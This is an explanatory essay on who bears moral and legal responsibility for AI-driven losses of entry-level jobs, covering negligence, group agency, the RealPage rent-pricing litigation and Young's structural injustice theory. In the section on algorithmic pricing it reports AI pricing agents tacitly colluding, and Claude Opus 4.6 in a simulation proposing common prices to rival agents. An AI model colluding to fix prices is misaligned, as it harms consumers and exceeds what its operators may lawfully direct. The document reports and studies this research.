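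On the other hand, nobody could live with a moral duty never to cost other people money. Anyone who switches to a better baker takes business from the old one, and Mill would have given the old baker no claim. Farnsworth suggests a middle course for the law that suits morality too. A duty to avoid causing economic loss needs a particular ground, such as a professional's relationship with a client, but a court facing a new kind of case should not presume that there is no duty.

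One such ground, more readily accepted in morality than in the common law, is that people should not impose a heavy loss on someone for a trivial gain. In the model, converting the last few positions earns the firm almost nothing, while each worker loses 0.70 of a wage. A manager who knows this and goes ahead is open to criticism. The case for blame weakens as the firm's gain from each position rises, and it never supports the formula's requirement that the firm automate nothing.

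### Blame for what someone failed to notice

Unlike that manager, the accountant in the invented town did not know what was at stake, because she never added up the training budgets of the five firms whose books she kept. Even if she owed the school-leavers a warning, it is disputed whether anyone can blame her for not giving it when the danger never crossed her mind.

The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that we usually cannot blame people for wrongs they do out of ignorance. A person is to blame for such an act, they say, only if she is to blame for her ignorance, and she is to blame for that only if it came from some earlier fault, such as failing to check a figure. But if she did not realise at the time that she ought to check, she was ignorant then too, and we have to look for a still earlier fault. The search can end only at a moment when she knew she was doing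 wrong and did it anyway, and the accountant may never have had such a moment. Rosen adds that these moments are so hard to identify, even in our own lives, that we should rarely be confident that anyone deserves blame.

George Sher rejects the assumption that people are responsible only for what they are aware of. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes a mother who collects her children from school on a hot day, gets caught up in a dispute, and forgets that she has left the dog in the car. She never knowingly took a risk, yet most people would hold her responsible. Sher argues that she is responsible because she had every reason to remember, and her lapse came from the same attitudes and habits of mind that make her the person she is. A defender of Rosen can reply that the mother did not choose those habits.

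Joseph Raz points out that a person can rely on herself to do many things, such as carry a cup across a room. If she drops the cup because her attention wanders, she regards the failure as her own, unlike one caused by a gust of wind, because disowning it would mean admitting that she can't reliably carry a cup. Raz concludes that people are responsible for failures within the range of what they can reliably do. His claim is weaker than the one Sher's opponents deny, because he thinks that someone can be responsible for a lapse without deserving blame.

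In "The Moral Neglect of Negligence" (2017), Seana Shiffrin objects to treating negligence as a lesser version of deliberate wrongdoing. She argues that morality requires more than good intentions. It also requires the work of taking care, which includes finding out how our activities affect other people and forming habits that help us notice those effects. Someone who never does this work has failed the people she owed it to, even if she never knowingly did wrong.

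Shiffrin's argument is the most convincing of these when applied to people who have taken on a task, since much of what a nurse or an auditor owes others is attention. It helps less with the accountant, because nobody had given her the job of watching the town's traineeships. If somebody had, Raz and Shiffrin could both explain why missing the problem was her failure, since adding up five budgets was well within her competence. Sher, Raz and Shiffrin all need a standard that she fell short of, and we only supposed that she owed the school-leavers a warning. If she didn't owe them one, Rosen's opponents have no more reason to blame her than he does.

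### Three parties who could see it coming

Some AI executives have publicly predicted job losses. On 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. That July, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Federal Reserve conference that some categories of job, such as customer support, would disappear altogether. After these statements, neither company could claim that it had never considered the possibility of job losses.

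But knowing that a loss is coming does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. Cuéllar cites an earlier California case in which investors lost money after relying on a careless audit. The court agreed that such losses were "certainly" foreseeable but held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Similarly, in the gale of 1928, the weather bureau knew more about the storm than anyone at sea, but the people towing the barges had the duty to get them into shelter.

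An AI developer is more closely connected to the harm than a weather bureau is, because it sells the product it is warning about. Whether it should have done more depends on what precautions were available. Withholding a model would be very costly and might save few jobs if a competitor released a similar one a few months later. It is much cheaper to publish data on which tasks customers hand over to AI, as Anthropic does, or to refrain from advertising software as a substitute for junior staff. Amodei also told Axios that AI producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Having publicly accepted that duty, he would be at fault if his company withheld evidence of job losses. However, a developer can completely fulfil this duty of candour while the losses continue.

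Rosen and Zimmerman would hesitate to blame the developers even for losses they foresaw. They think that to be blameworthy, a person has to know that the act is wrong, not just what its consequences will be. An executive who expects many people to lose their jobs, but sincerely believes that the technology will do far more good than harm, does not think that selling it is wrong. Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, deny that mistaken moral beliefs excuse anyone. The executive's forecast shows only that someone could have foreseen the job losses.

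Employers had less warning at first, but some now have plenty. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that when Jack Dorsey announced the job cuts at Block in February 2026, he predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion about AI within a year. An executive who believes that has reason to expect dismissed staff to struggle to find similar work. This increases the expected injury, which strengthens the case for precautions such as longer notice or retraining. Staff who gave up other opportunities to work for the company have the clearest claim to these precautions.

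A duty to people the firm has never met is harder to justify. The most promising basis is the principle of fair play, which H.L.A. Hart stated in 1955 and under which those who benefit from other people's efforts in a shared practice should do their part when their turn comes. An employer that recruits experienced bookkeepers benefits from training that other employers paid for. If it could easily afford a trainee but takes none, it leaves the cost of training to them. The principle would not apply to a firm that cannot afford a trainee, like the garage, or to one that no longer needs bookkeepers of any age.

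Legislators are in a different position because they have accepted responsibility for the rules that everyone else works under. No court would find them negligent for failing to pass a law, but their office gives them a duty that a forecast alone would not. Some were clearly aware of the issue by November 2025, when US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large employers report how many jobs they had cut or left unfilled because of AI.

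Legislators can reasonably hesitate over expensive measures while economists still disagree about whether AI or interest rates caused most of the damage. But that disagreement is a poor excuse for not collecting information, because a reporting requirement costs little and is useful whichever side is right. Legislators who are told that the data are inadequate and decline for years to improve them are behaving like the tugs' owner, who could have received the forecast by buying an inexpensive radio.

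### Judging by hindsight

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) explains that the law judges an action by what was knowable at the time, not simply by whether it turned out badly. The typical mistake in accusing someone of negligence is to assume the accused should have known then what we know now.

People find it difficult to judge a precaution without being influenced by knowledge of the outcome. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. A second group saw similar evidence but learned that the flood had happened, and more than half of them judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution. The second group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had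 been. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

In arguments about AI and jobs, people usually make this mistake by claiming that the industry knew, without saying who knew what and when. The shortfall in young workers' employment had reached 15% by July 2025, and most of it had built up before Amodei gave his warning. In March 2023, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of US workers, but they did not say whether the models would help those workers or replace them. An employer that closed a traineeship that spring had no payroll study or agreed forecast to consult.

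Another sign is that the accuser quotes only the predictions that came true. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. A hospital that followed this advice would have been short of radiologists in the early 2020s. Employers who had heard such forecasts had some reason to doubt the next one.

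Hand dealt with the problem in 1932 by relying on what people did before they knew the outcome. Four other tows had taken shelter that day after the morning forecast, and he valued this evidence because their masters had acted on the same information, at the same time, with nothing to gain from blaming anyone. He gave less weight to the testimony of the *Hooper*'s master that he too would have turned back, because the lawyer's question had described the forecast as a "storm warning" and the master had seized on those words.

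The same kind of evidence exists for hiring. In August 2025 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, said that replacing junior employees with AI was one of the dumbest ideas he had heard, because in ten years a company that did so would have nobody who had learned the work. His remark shows that a well-informed employer could by then see a reason to keep hiring beginners, but not that a bookkeeping firm with thirty staff should have seen one two years earlier.

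## Testing whether a group acted as one agent

An organisation may be at fault even if nobody in it was careless, but only if it can make a decision that is more than the sum of its members' decisions. The ten employers in the invented town never decided anything together, so they could not be at fault in this way. A company whose board votes to replace a department with software might be.

### What makes a group an agent

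In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of who reports to whom and who may decide what, and rules for which decisions count as the company's, such as a rule that a majority vote at a properly called board meeting binds the firm. When a bank's directors vote in this way to close its trainee scheme, the bank has closed it, even if one director wanted to save money and another to please the chair. But if a branch manager turns a trainee away because of a private grudge, French would attribute the grudge to the manager alone.

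French's account explains when an act belongs to a company, but it does not show that a company's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Christian List and Philip Pettit show this in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that forms beliefs about the world, has aims, and acts on both in a reasonably consistent way. Consistency is difficult for groups because majority voting can produce contradictory group judgements even when each member's own judgements are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

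Take an insurance company with three directors and a fixed policy on automation. It automates a department if and only if the software is as accurate as the staff, the change pays for itself within two years, and the company has other posts for everyone displaced. The directors are deciding whether to automate the claims department, which has twelve clerks.

| | Accurate enough? | Pays for itself? | Other posts for all? | Automate? |
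|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director thinks that a different condition fails, so all three want to keep the department. But two of the three directors think each condition is met. If the directors vote only on the final question, the company keeps the clerks, although its minutes record that it has met every condition for replacing them. If they vote on each condition and apply the policy to the results, the company automates the department, although every director wanted to keep it.

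List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. Suppose a group votes on logically connected questions, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. Whatever the rule, some combination of individually consistent views will lead the group to inconsistent answers. To stay consistent, a group must therefore be prepared to hold some views that most of its members reject, and in that sense it has a mind of its own.

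On their account, a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and get evidence about what is at stake, and controls which option it takes. The insurer meets all three requirements. Suppose it votes on the conditions, goes ahead, and then finds that Ann was right about the other posts. Twelve clerks lose their jobs. Ann saw the problem. Ben and Cara misjudged it, but suppose their estimates were reasonable given the figures they had, and neither wanted to automate anyway. None of the directors seems to deserve blame, but the company may, because it used a procedure that let it dismiss twelve people without anyone having to ask whether this was right overall.

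Such cases are probably less common than the example suggests. Three directors in one room would notice that they all disliked the outcome, and List and Pettit recommend that a group reconsider conflicting judgements. Directors who noticed and went ahead anyway would each be at fault. A company alone is more likely to be at fault when it is large, different departments judge accuracy, cost and redeployment, and nobody sees all three answers.

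### Whether only people can be to blame

The philosopher H. D. Lewis rejected collective responsibility in his 1948 essay "Collective Responsibility", written when many people were asking whether the German nation as a whole was guilty. He held that nobody can be morally responsible for what someone else did, and he called the opposite view barbarous. This is a strong objection to blaming every member of a group, but it is weaker against List and Pettit, who can say that the insurer is at fault without saying that Ann is.

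Manuel Velasquez's 1983 objection applies to them more directly. A company acts only when people do things, such as signing dismissal letters. Velasquez argued that the person who forms the intention and carries it out is responsible, and that a company's "intention" is only a figure of speech. Pettit replies by comparing the company to a flask of boiling water that cracks when a molecule strikes a weak spot in the glass. That molecule triggers the crack, but the boiling makes it almost certain that some molecule will. Similarly, one manager signed the letters, but the insurer's policy and chain of command ensured that someone would, which explains why the clerks would have lost their jobs whoever held the post.

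A more recent critic, Amy Sepinwall, argues that blame is out of place because a company cannot feel guilt. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess answer that a company can have something that works like guilt, since it can recognise that it did wrong, change its policy and try to make amends. It is hard to settle whether that is enough for a company to deserve resentment. But a company that can weigh reasons and correct itself can at least be at fault in the sense that matters to the clerks, who want it to admit the mistake and put it right.

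Critics also worry that blaming the company lets its executives escape blame, a known danger in the problem of many hands. But if the insurer's chief executive had hidden a report showing that there were no other posts, the executive and the company could both be fully to blame, like the two assassins who shot the same mayor.

### Groups with no way of deciding

In 1970 Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible for doing nothing. She imagined strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another. They could easily overpower the attacker together, but none could alone. Held argued that the collection is responsible if it fails to act, because any reasonable person could see what was needed.

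Held then imagined three strangers who find a man trapped and bleeding in a collapsed building. They could free him in several ways, but they cannot agree on one, and he dies. Because no plan was obviously right, Held thought the strangers were not responsible for failing to carry out any particular one. She thought they were responsible for failing to form a group that could choose a plan.

The ten employers in the town have no reason to organise before the first September, since nine of them do not know that anything is wrong. By the next summer they all know. They could take turns with a trainee, pay jointly for more seats at the college or ask the council for help, and none of these is obviously best. They are then in the same position as the strangers at the collapsed building, and by Held's argument they would be responsible for not even holding a meeting. Her argument is hard to extend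 to a whole country because millions of employers, unlike the strangers, cannot see the person in need or all talk to each other.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that a person is accountable for a harm that a group causes if she intentionally does her part in what the group is doing, even if her part makes no difference. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been missing, but each airman knew the raid's purpose and meant to contribute to it.

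On this account, responsibility depends heavily on whether employers share a plan. If the town's employers had agreed over dinner to stop training beginners, each would be accountable for all ten lost places. They made no such agreement, and no one has shown that the employers behind the American shortfall did. Kutz recognised that his account fits less well when people cause harm without a shared plan, as millions of consumers did when they damaged the ozone layer.

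More recent writers disagree about whether an unorganised group can have duties. Suppose two strangers find a child pinned under a beam that takes two people to lift. Anne Schwenkenbecher argues in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) that the strangers can have a joint duty to lift the beam, which they hold together although neither holds it alone. Stephanie Collins denies this in *Group Duties* (2019). She argues that only agents can have duties, because a duty has to be able to guide somebody's decision, and two strangers have no shared way of deciding. On her view, each stranger does have a duty to take steps towards lifting the beam, such as calling the other over.

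If both strangers walk away, each can truthfully say that she could not have lifted the beam alone and that the other was not going to help. Someone who believes in joint duties can answer that the two failed in a duty they held together. Collins can answer that each failed in a duty of her own, because neither offered to help.

The two views give different verdicts when people do make an effort. Suppose the joiner calls a meeting about next summer's traineeships and nobody comes. On Collins's view, he has probably done his duty, and the nine others have not. If all ten attend and honestly try to find a solution but fail, Collins's view implies that nobody has failed in a duty, even though the school-leavers still have no places. A defender of joint duties can say that the ten still owe the school-leavers something, provided a solution was within their power. Collins's view is easier to act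 on because it gives each employer something to do right away, but it may excuse a group too easily when well-meant effort fails.

### Landlords who used the same pricing program

Some groups are more coordinated than a crowd but less so than a company. Suppose the town's accountant had advised each of her five client firms how many trainees to take, based on all five firms' training budgets, and they had all followed her advice. The firms would never have met, but it would be odd to call their decisions separate. US courts have considered a similar arrangement in the market for rented flats.

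RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two RealPage programs, AIRM and YieldStar, took confidential records from the software that competing landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. These records included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage used such data to train models that predict, for example, how likely a tenant is to renew, and then recommended a price to each landlord. A landlord who used these recommendations was therefore relying partly on its rivals' private data.

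The department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data and use the software to align their prices. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. The landlords had signed contracts with RealPage rather than with each other. But the department alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew what the software was designed to do, and that they described prices moving together as "a rising tide". It also alleged that built-in rules, called guardrails, tended to push rents above the competitive level, and that rival landlords discussed pricing strategy at RealPage's user meetings.

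The department and RealPage agreed on a settlement in November 2025. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate recommended rents. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. Its existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and any new model trained on confidential data may not distinguish areas within the country. RealPage may not stop landlords from overriding a recommended price. If the software limits how far a rent can rise, it must limit falls equally, and each landlord must set the limit for itself. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years.

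A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). That ended the federal government's case against RealPage but not the states' cases. The Charlotte station WSOC-TV confirmed that North Carolina was continuing its case. The state alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in its main cities. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue for. A group of states has asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

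Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, settled with the Justice Department in August 2025 and agreed to stop using software of this kind. A judge approved the deal in March 2026. Courthouse News reports that Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million. It had separately agreed to pay $50 million to settle a class action by renters. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that another landlord, LivCor, also settled with nine states for $7 million, and that its settlement became final in June.

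The renters' class action ended in October 2026, when a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Those settlements limit what some other states can recover. The same court had already ruled that the attorneys general of Maryland, New Jersey and three other jurisdictions could seek fines and injunctions but could not claim money on behalf of their residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

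RealPage has not admitted wrongdoing, and a lawyer for the company said in November 2025 that its use of pooled, anonymised data had led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. The defendants who settled the class action also deny the allegations. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for those settlements, states that the court has not decided who is right. The settlements therefore do not establish that the landlords had an agreement.

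By French's test, RealPage and each landlord company are agents, but the landlords together are not, because they had no procedure for deciding on a rent as a group. If the department's allegations are true, Kutz's test gives a different result, because each landlord knowingly did its part in an arrangement for raising rents. A landlord with only a few hundred flats would be accountable along with the rest. But a landlord that bought the program to save office work, without knowing whose data it used, would not be complicit, though it may have been careless not to ask.

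The accusation against RealPage depends on the pooling of rival landlords' secrets and on a design that aligned their decisions. Buying the same AI model does not alone put employers in the landlords' position. The nearest equivalent in the labour market would be a recruitment program that collected competing firms' confidential hiring plans and used them to recommend how many beginners each should hire.

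### Prices that rise without an agreement

Prices can also rise together when sellers share neither data nor a supplier. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues were the first to show this clearly for self-learning programs, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They put two simple programs in a simulated market, where each repeatedly set the price of one product. The programs began with no knowledge of the market, tried out prices, and kept a running estimate of how profitable each price was, given what both sellers had charged in the previous round.

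The economists measured profits on a scale from 0, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100, the profit a single monopolist would make. Two programs typically scored between 70 and 90. The average was 64 with three sellers and 56 with four. To find out what kept prices high, the economists forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, which made the undercutting unprofitable, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had no means of communicating, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

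Critics pointed out that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than would be practical for a real shop. Language models need far fewer. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had sellers based on GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds, and their prices settled well above the competitive level. The instructions did not mention collusion. When the researchers changed the wording slightly to remind the model that a lower price usually sells more, prices fell but remained above the competitive level. The plans the models wrote for themselves suggested that they held prices up partly to avoid a price war.

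Models that can write to one another may make a deal. In a simulation that Andon Labs published in February 2026, AI models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and they accepted, which is an agreement in the ordinary sense even though no human seller made it.

These are simulations, but there is some evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software.

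Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only to agreements. Two sellers whose programs independently arrive at high prices have probably not broken it, even if their customers lose as much as they would to a cartel. The sellers are not a group agent, and they have no shared plan to be complicit in. Each is still responsible for its own choice of program. A seller that could have read the research and never checks how its program sets prices may be negligent, though a court would have trouble finding a law it broke.

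Most of the employers who cut junior hiring are more like these sellers than like RealPage's customers, because the harm comes from separate decisions that happen to be similar.

### AI companies, employers and governments

A single AI company is a group agent because it has a board, managers and policies, can study the effects of its products, and controls what it sells. If it collects evidence that customers are using a product to replace beginners, but its procedures never bring that evidence to anyone who could act on it, the company may be at fault even if every employee did their job correctly.

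AI developers as a group have no board and no binding way to settle disagreements, but they can coordinate, as a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December shows (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. Both also promised to strengthen safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, and to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

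*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) describes such a joint statement as rare, but it is not the only case of cooperation. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to share information about attempts to copy their models.

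Developers who say that competition makes all coordination impossible are therefore wrong. But both examples favoured cooperation, because the companies were protecting their own systems and products, and in the cryptography case they had a government to consult. Restraint on behalf of young workers would cost them sales and mostly benefit people who are not their customers. Their cooperation also doesn't make them a single agent, since each company could have refused to sign and neither can decide for the other.

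Competition law sets a further limit. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and wrote that some of the necessary conversations would need a narrow exemption from competition law. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within a week of the essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes the alleged harm as a loss of value to people who pay for AI subscriptions.

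The companies have little support for an antitrust exemption. They have approached Congress and federal regulators, but the Trump administration calls their request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao also oppose an exemption in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most rejected it but thought official guidance would help. One warned against letting safety benefits offset a loss of competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. Engineers had defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected this defence.

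An agreement among developers not to sell tools that replace beginners would be at least as risky. So would an agreement among employers to limit automation, including the one that would have raised the ten firms' joint profit in the automation model. It would be unfair to blame companies for not making an agreement that the law probably forbids, but they have lawful alternatives. Each developer can publish data on how customers use its models, and US law has long allowed rivals to lobby together for new legislation. If Held is right that people can be responsible for failing to organise, developers could reasonably be expected to try organising in these ways.

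The employers in a country do not together form an agent, and they have no shared plan. But some of them belong to trade associations, which pass French's test because they have boards, budgets and policies. An association that knows its members have stopped training beginners could set up a shared training scheme. If it spends its money opposing a training levy instead, that decision is the association's own, and a small firm that pays its subscription but never attends a meeting has at most a minor part in it.

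A state passes the test most clearly. It has procedures for making laws, it can collect evidence that no company has, and it continues to exist when its members change. Suppose a tax rule favours software over wages, and every legislator who voted for it has since retired. The state that made the rule still exists and still enforces it.

A state can also contradict itself as the insurer did. One majority may want more training places, another may want lower taxes, and a third may refuse to cut anything else. If the legislature then does nothing for young workers, each member may be able to point to a sensible proposal they supported. The state is still answerable for the result because, unlike Held's strangers, it already has a procedure for making decisions and can change that procedure if it keeps ending in deadlock.

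## Structural injustice: assigning the work of changing the rules

A legislature can change a rule that harms young workers, but it seldom does so unless somebody presses it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young spent her last years asking who has to do that work when nobody is to blame. She answered that everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain an unjust arrangement shares the task of changing it, and that what each person should do depends on their position. Most later writers on structural injustice start from this theory, including those who think it fails.

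### Sandy's search for a flat

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. She has to move because a developer has bought her run-down city apartment building and plans to turn it into condominiums. She commutes more than three hours a day by bus, so she sees the move as a chance to live closer to work. An agent at a flat-finding service goes out of his way to help, but the few flats near the mall are very expensive, and most of the suburban ones she can afford are on the far side of the city. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. So she buys a car, and after two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from the mall, where she will sleep in the living room. Then she learns that she must deposit three months'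 rent, as landlords usually require. She has spent her savings on the down payment for the car and now faces homelessness.

Nobody in the story wrongs Sandy, but Young still calls her situation an injustice because Sandy did not bring it on herself and it was not sheer bad luck, like a lightning strike. Anyone could predict that a city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit building would have too few decent, cheap flats. Hayek would have asked who had been unjust to Sandy. Young can grant that nobody had, because she locates the injustice in how people's normal, lawful actions combine.

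She calls the source of the problem a structure, meaning the rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings that people find in place when they act, together with the combined results of their actions. Sandy helps to maintain one. She wants to live in the suburbs partly because most people think suburbs are better for families. When enough people act on that belief, the suburbs get better schools and shops while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money. This makes the belief more accurate and also makes suburban flats more expensive.

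Young later defined structural injustice as a condition in which people's combined actions within institutions put large categories of people "under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation of the means to develop" and use their abilities, while giving others power over them or an abundance of resources. A first job is one of the main ways people develop their abilities, so a lasting shortage of first jobs could meet this definition even if every graduate found some other work. A single bad year would not, because the threat has to be systematic.

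### Liability and social connection

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. An accuser identifies an agent and shows that the agent's action caused the harm and that the agent acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. Blame, punishment or compensation may follow. She includes strict liability, under which someone must pay even if not at fault, because it also holds a particular party responsible for a past event.

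She did not want to abolish this model. Banks that refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods and landlords who let their buildings decay deserve blame and some punishment. But punishing them all would leave a city with too few cheap flats.

Young proposed the social connection model to cover what the liability model leaves out, and developed it using the example of clothing factories. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. In the Philippines, an order passed through an American importer, a local exporter and a local contractor before it reached the factories, which gave some of the work to people sewing at home. A factory manager who beats or cheats workers is to blame for doing so. But many factory owners could truthfully say that they were close to insolvency and would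 lose their orders if they paid more. Activists nevertheless asked shoppers and universities to take responsibility for conditions in these factories, and many did, although they had never dealt with the workers. Young thought the liability model could not explain why this request made sense.

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), the full version of the essay, lists five features that distinguish the social connection model, which correspond to the rows of this table.

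| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The few who caused the harm, which clears everyone else | Everyone whose actions help to produce the injustice |
| What is wrong | A departure from normal conditions | Normal conditions, if they are themselves unjust |
| Main direction | Backward, to a finished event | Forward, to a process that is still going on |
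| How people hold it | Separately | Together, since nobody can isolate each person's part |
| How people discharge it | By accepting a penalty or paying compensation | Only by joining with others to change the process |

The last row matters most in practice. One shopper who stops buying sweatshop clothes does not change how anyone makes them, so on Young's account she has not yet met her responsibility. She would have to persuade others, join a campaign or press a government for better rules. Young therefore calls this responsibility political, using the word to cover more than what governments do.

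In the 2003 lecture she also distinguishes responsibilities from duties, following the philosopher Robert Goodin. A duty specifies an act, and whoever performs the act has fulfilled the duty. A responsibility specifies a result and leaves people to judge how to achieve it. For example, an employer fulfills a duty to report its hiring figures by sending them in, but doing so would not fulfill a responsibility for the next generation of bookkeepers.

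Young also had a tactical reason for avoiding blame. She argued that people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and when thousands contribute to a harm, they always find someone. This is plausible, but she offered no study to support it, and there are examples against it. Nike agreed in 1998 to raise the minimum age in its suppliers' factories after years of campaigns that blamed the company by name.

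### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

If everyone who takes part is responsible, most people are responsible for far more injustices than they could work on. Young therefore offered guides for deciding what to do. Her 2003 lecture lists connection, power, privilege and interest. *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, replaces connection with collective ability.

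Power is the capacity to influence the process that produces the injustice. The head of a planning board has much more of it than a tenant. People with limited time should concentrate on the injustices they can do most about, but those with the most power often benefit from leaving things as they are. Young concluded that people with less power have to press the more powerful to act.

Privilege means having gained from the structure. A well-paid tenant who moves into a converted building has little influence over housing policy, but she can give up some of her advantage without serious hardship. Young bases the tenant's greater responsibility on this ability to adapt, not on guilt for renting the flat.

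Interest is what someone stands to gain from change. Victims usually have the most, and they also know things that outsiders do not. In the clothing industry, companies' factory inspection schemes often failed or made matters worse when they left workers out.

Collective ability is the capacity to act through an existing group. Members of a union, a church or a shareholders' association can act together sooner than strangers with the same grievance, who first have to find one another.

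Young did not rank the four guides or say how to weigh them against each other. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares in AI companies has gained from their rise but has almost no power over them. Her former union may have some power but little interest in the matter. She can use the guides to work out what she could do, which is probably to write to the fund's trustees, but not how much effort she owes.

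### Can people escape blame by waiting?

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, objected that Young's account of responsibility looks only forward. Suppose a trade association knows in 2026 that its members have stopped training beginners, and postpones a joint training scheme every year until 2030. On Young's account, critics can tell the association in 2030 that it should act now, but they cannot blame it for the four lost years. Nussbaum thought this was too lenient, because someone who fails to meet a responsibility in time is at fault for neglecting it.

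Young allowed criticism of people who do nothing, but it is hard to say how such criticism differs from blame. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020), Gunnemyr suggested that Young meant something like a teacher's comments on a draft, which point out what is missing without accusing the student.

He also observes that Young could accept Nussbaum's point with little change to her view. A new chief executive is not to blame for a company's existing losses but is responsible for dealing with them and can later be blamed for ignoring them. Likewise, people would still be responsible because they take part in an unjust process, and would be at fault only if they neglected that responsibility. This seems right, but in practice, if people may choose how and when to act, nobody can say exactly when they have failed. Blaming them for neglect therefore requires a definite task with a deadline.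 Without one, the association can always answer that it was working on something else that year.

### Who is left out, and who should be

Gunnemyr's main argument is that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it.

To show that it is not necessary, he borrows a case from the philosopher Maeve McKeown. Parents in northern Thailand and neighbouring countries sell teenage daughters to brothels, where a contract binds each girl to work until the owner decides she has repaid her price with interest. Suppose people who have no part in this trade could do a great deal to stop it with little sacrifice. Surely they should. But if only participants are responsible, the task falls to customers, owners and brokers, who are the least likely to take it on.

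McKeown replies that in a global economy everyone is connected to everyone else. Gunnemyr thinks this weakens the idea too much, since buying bread at a local supermarket would then give people a responsibility for Thai brothels. It also excludes some people who do have a responsibility. He imagines scientists who live entirely outside the world economy and discover a cheap way to improve conditions in clothing factories. They would have a responsibility to share it, even though they had no economic connection to the factories.

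A defender of Young can answer that outsiders have obligations of a different kind. Young accepted that people owe one another some help simply as human beings, and thought that justice demands more from people who cooperate. Gunnemyr still finds a tension in her theory, because she gives the ability to help great weight in deciding what participants should do but none in deciding who is responsible.

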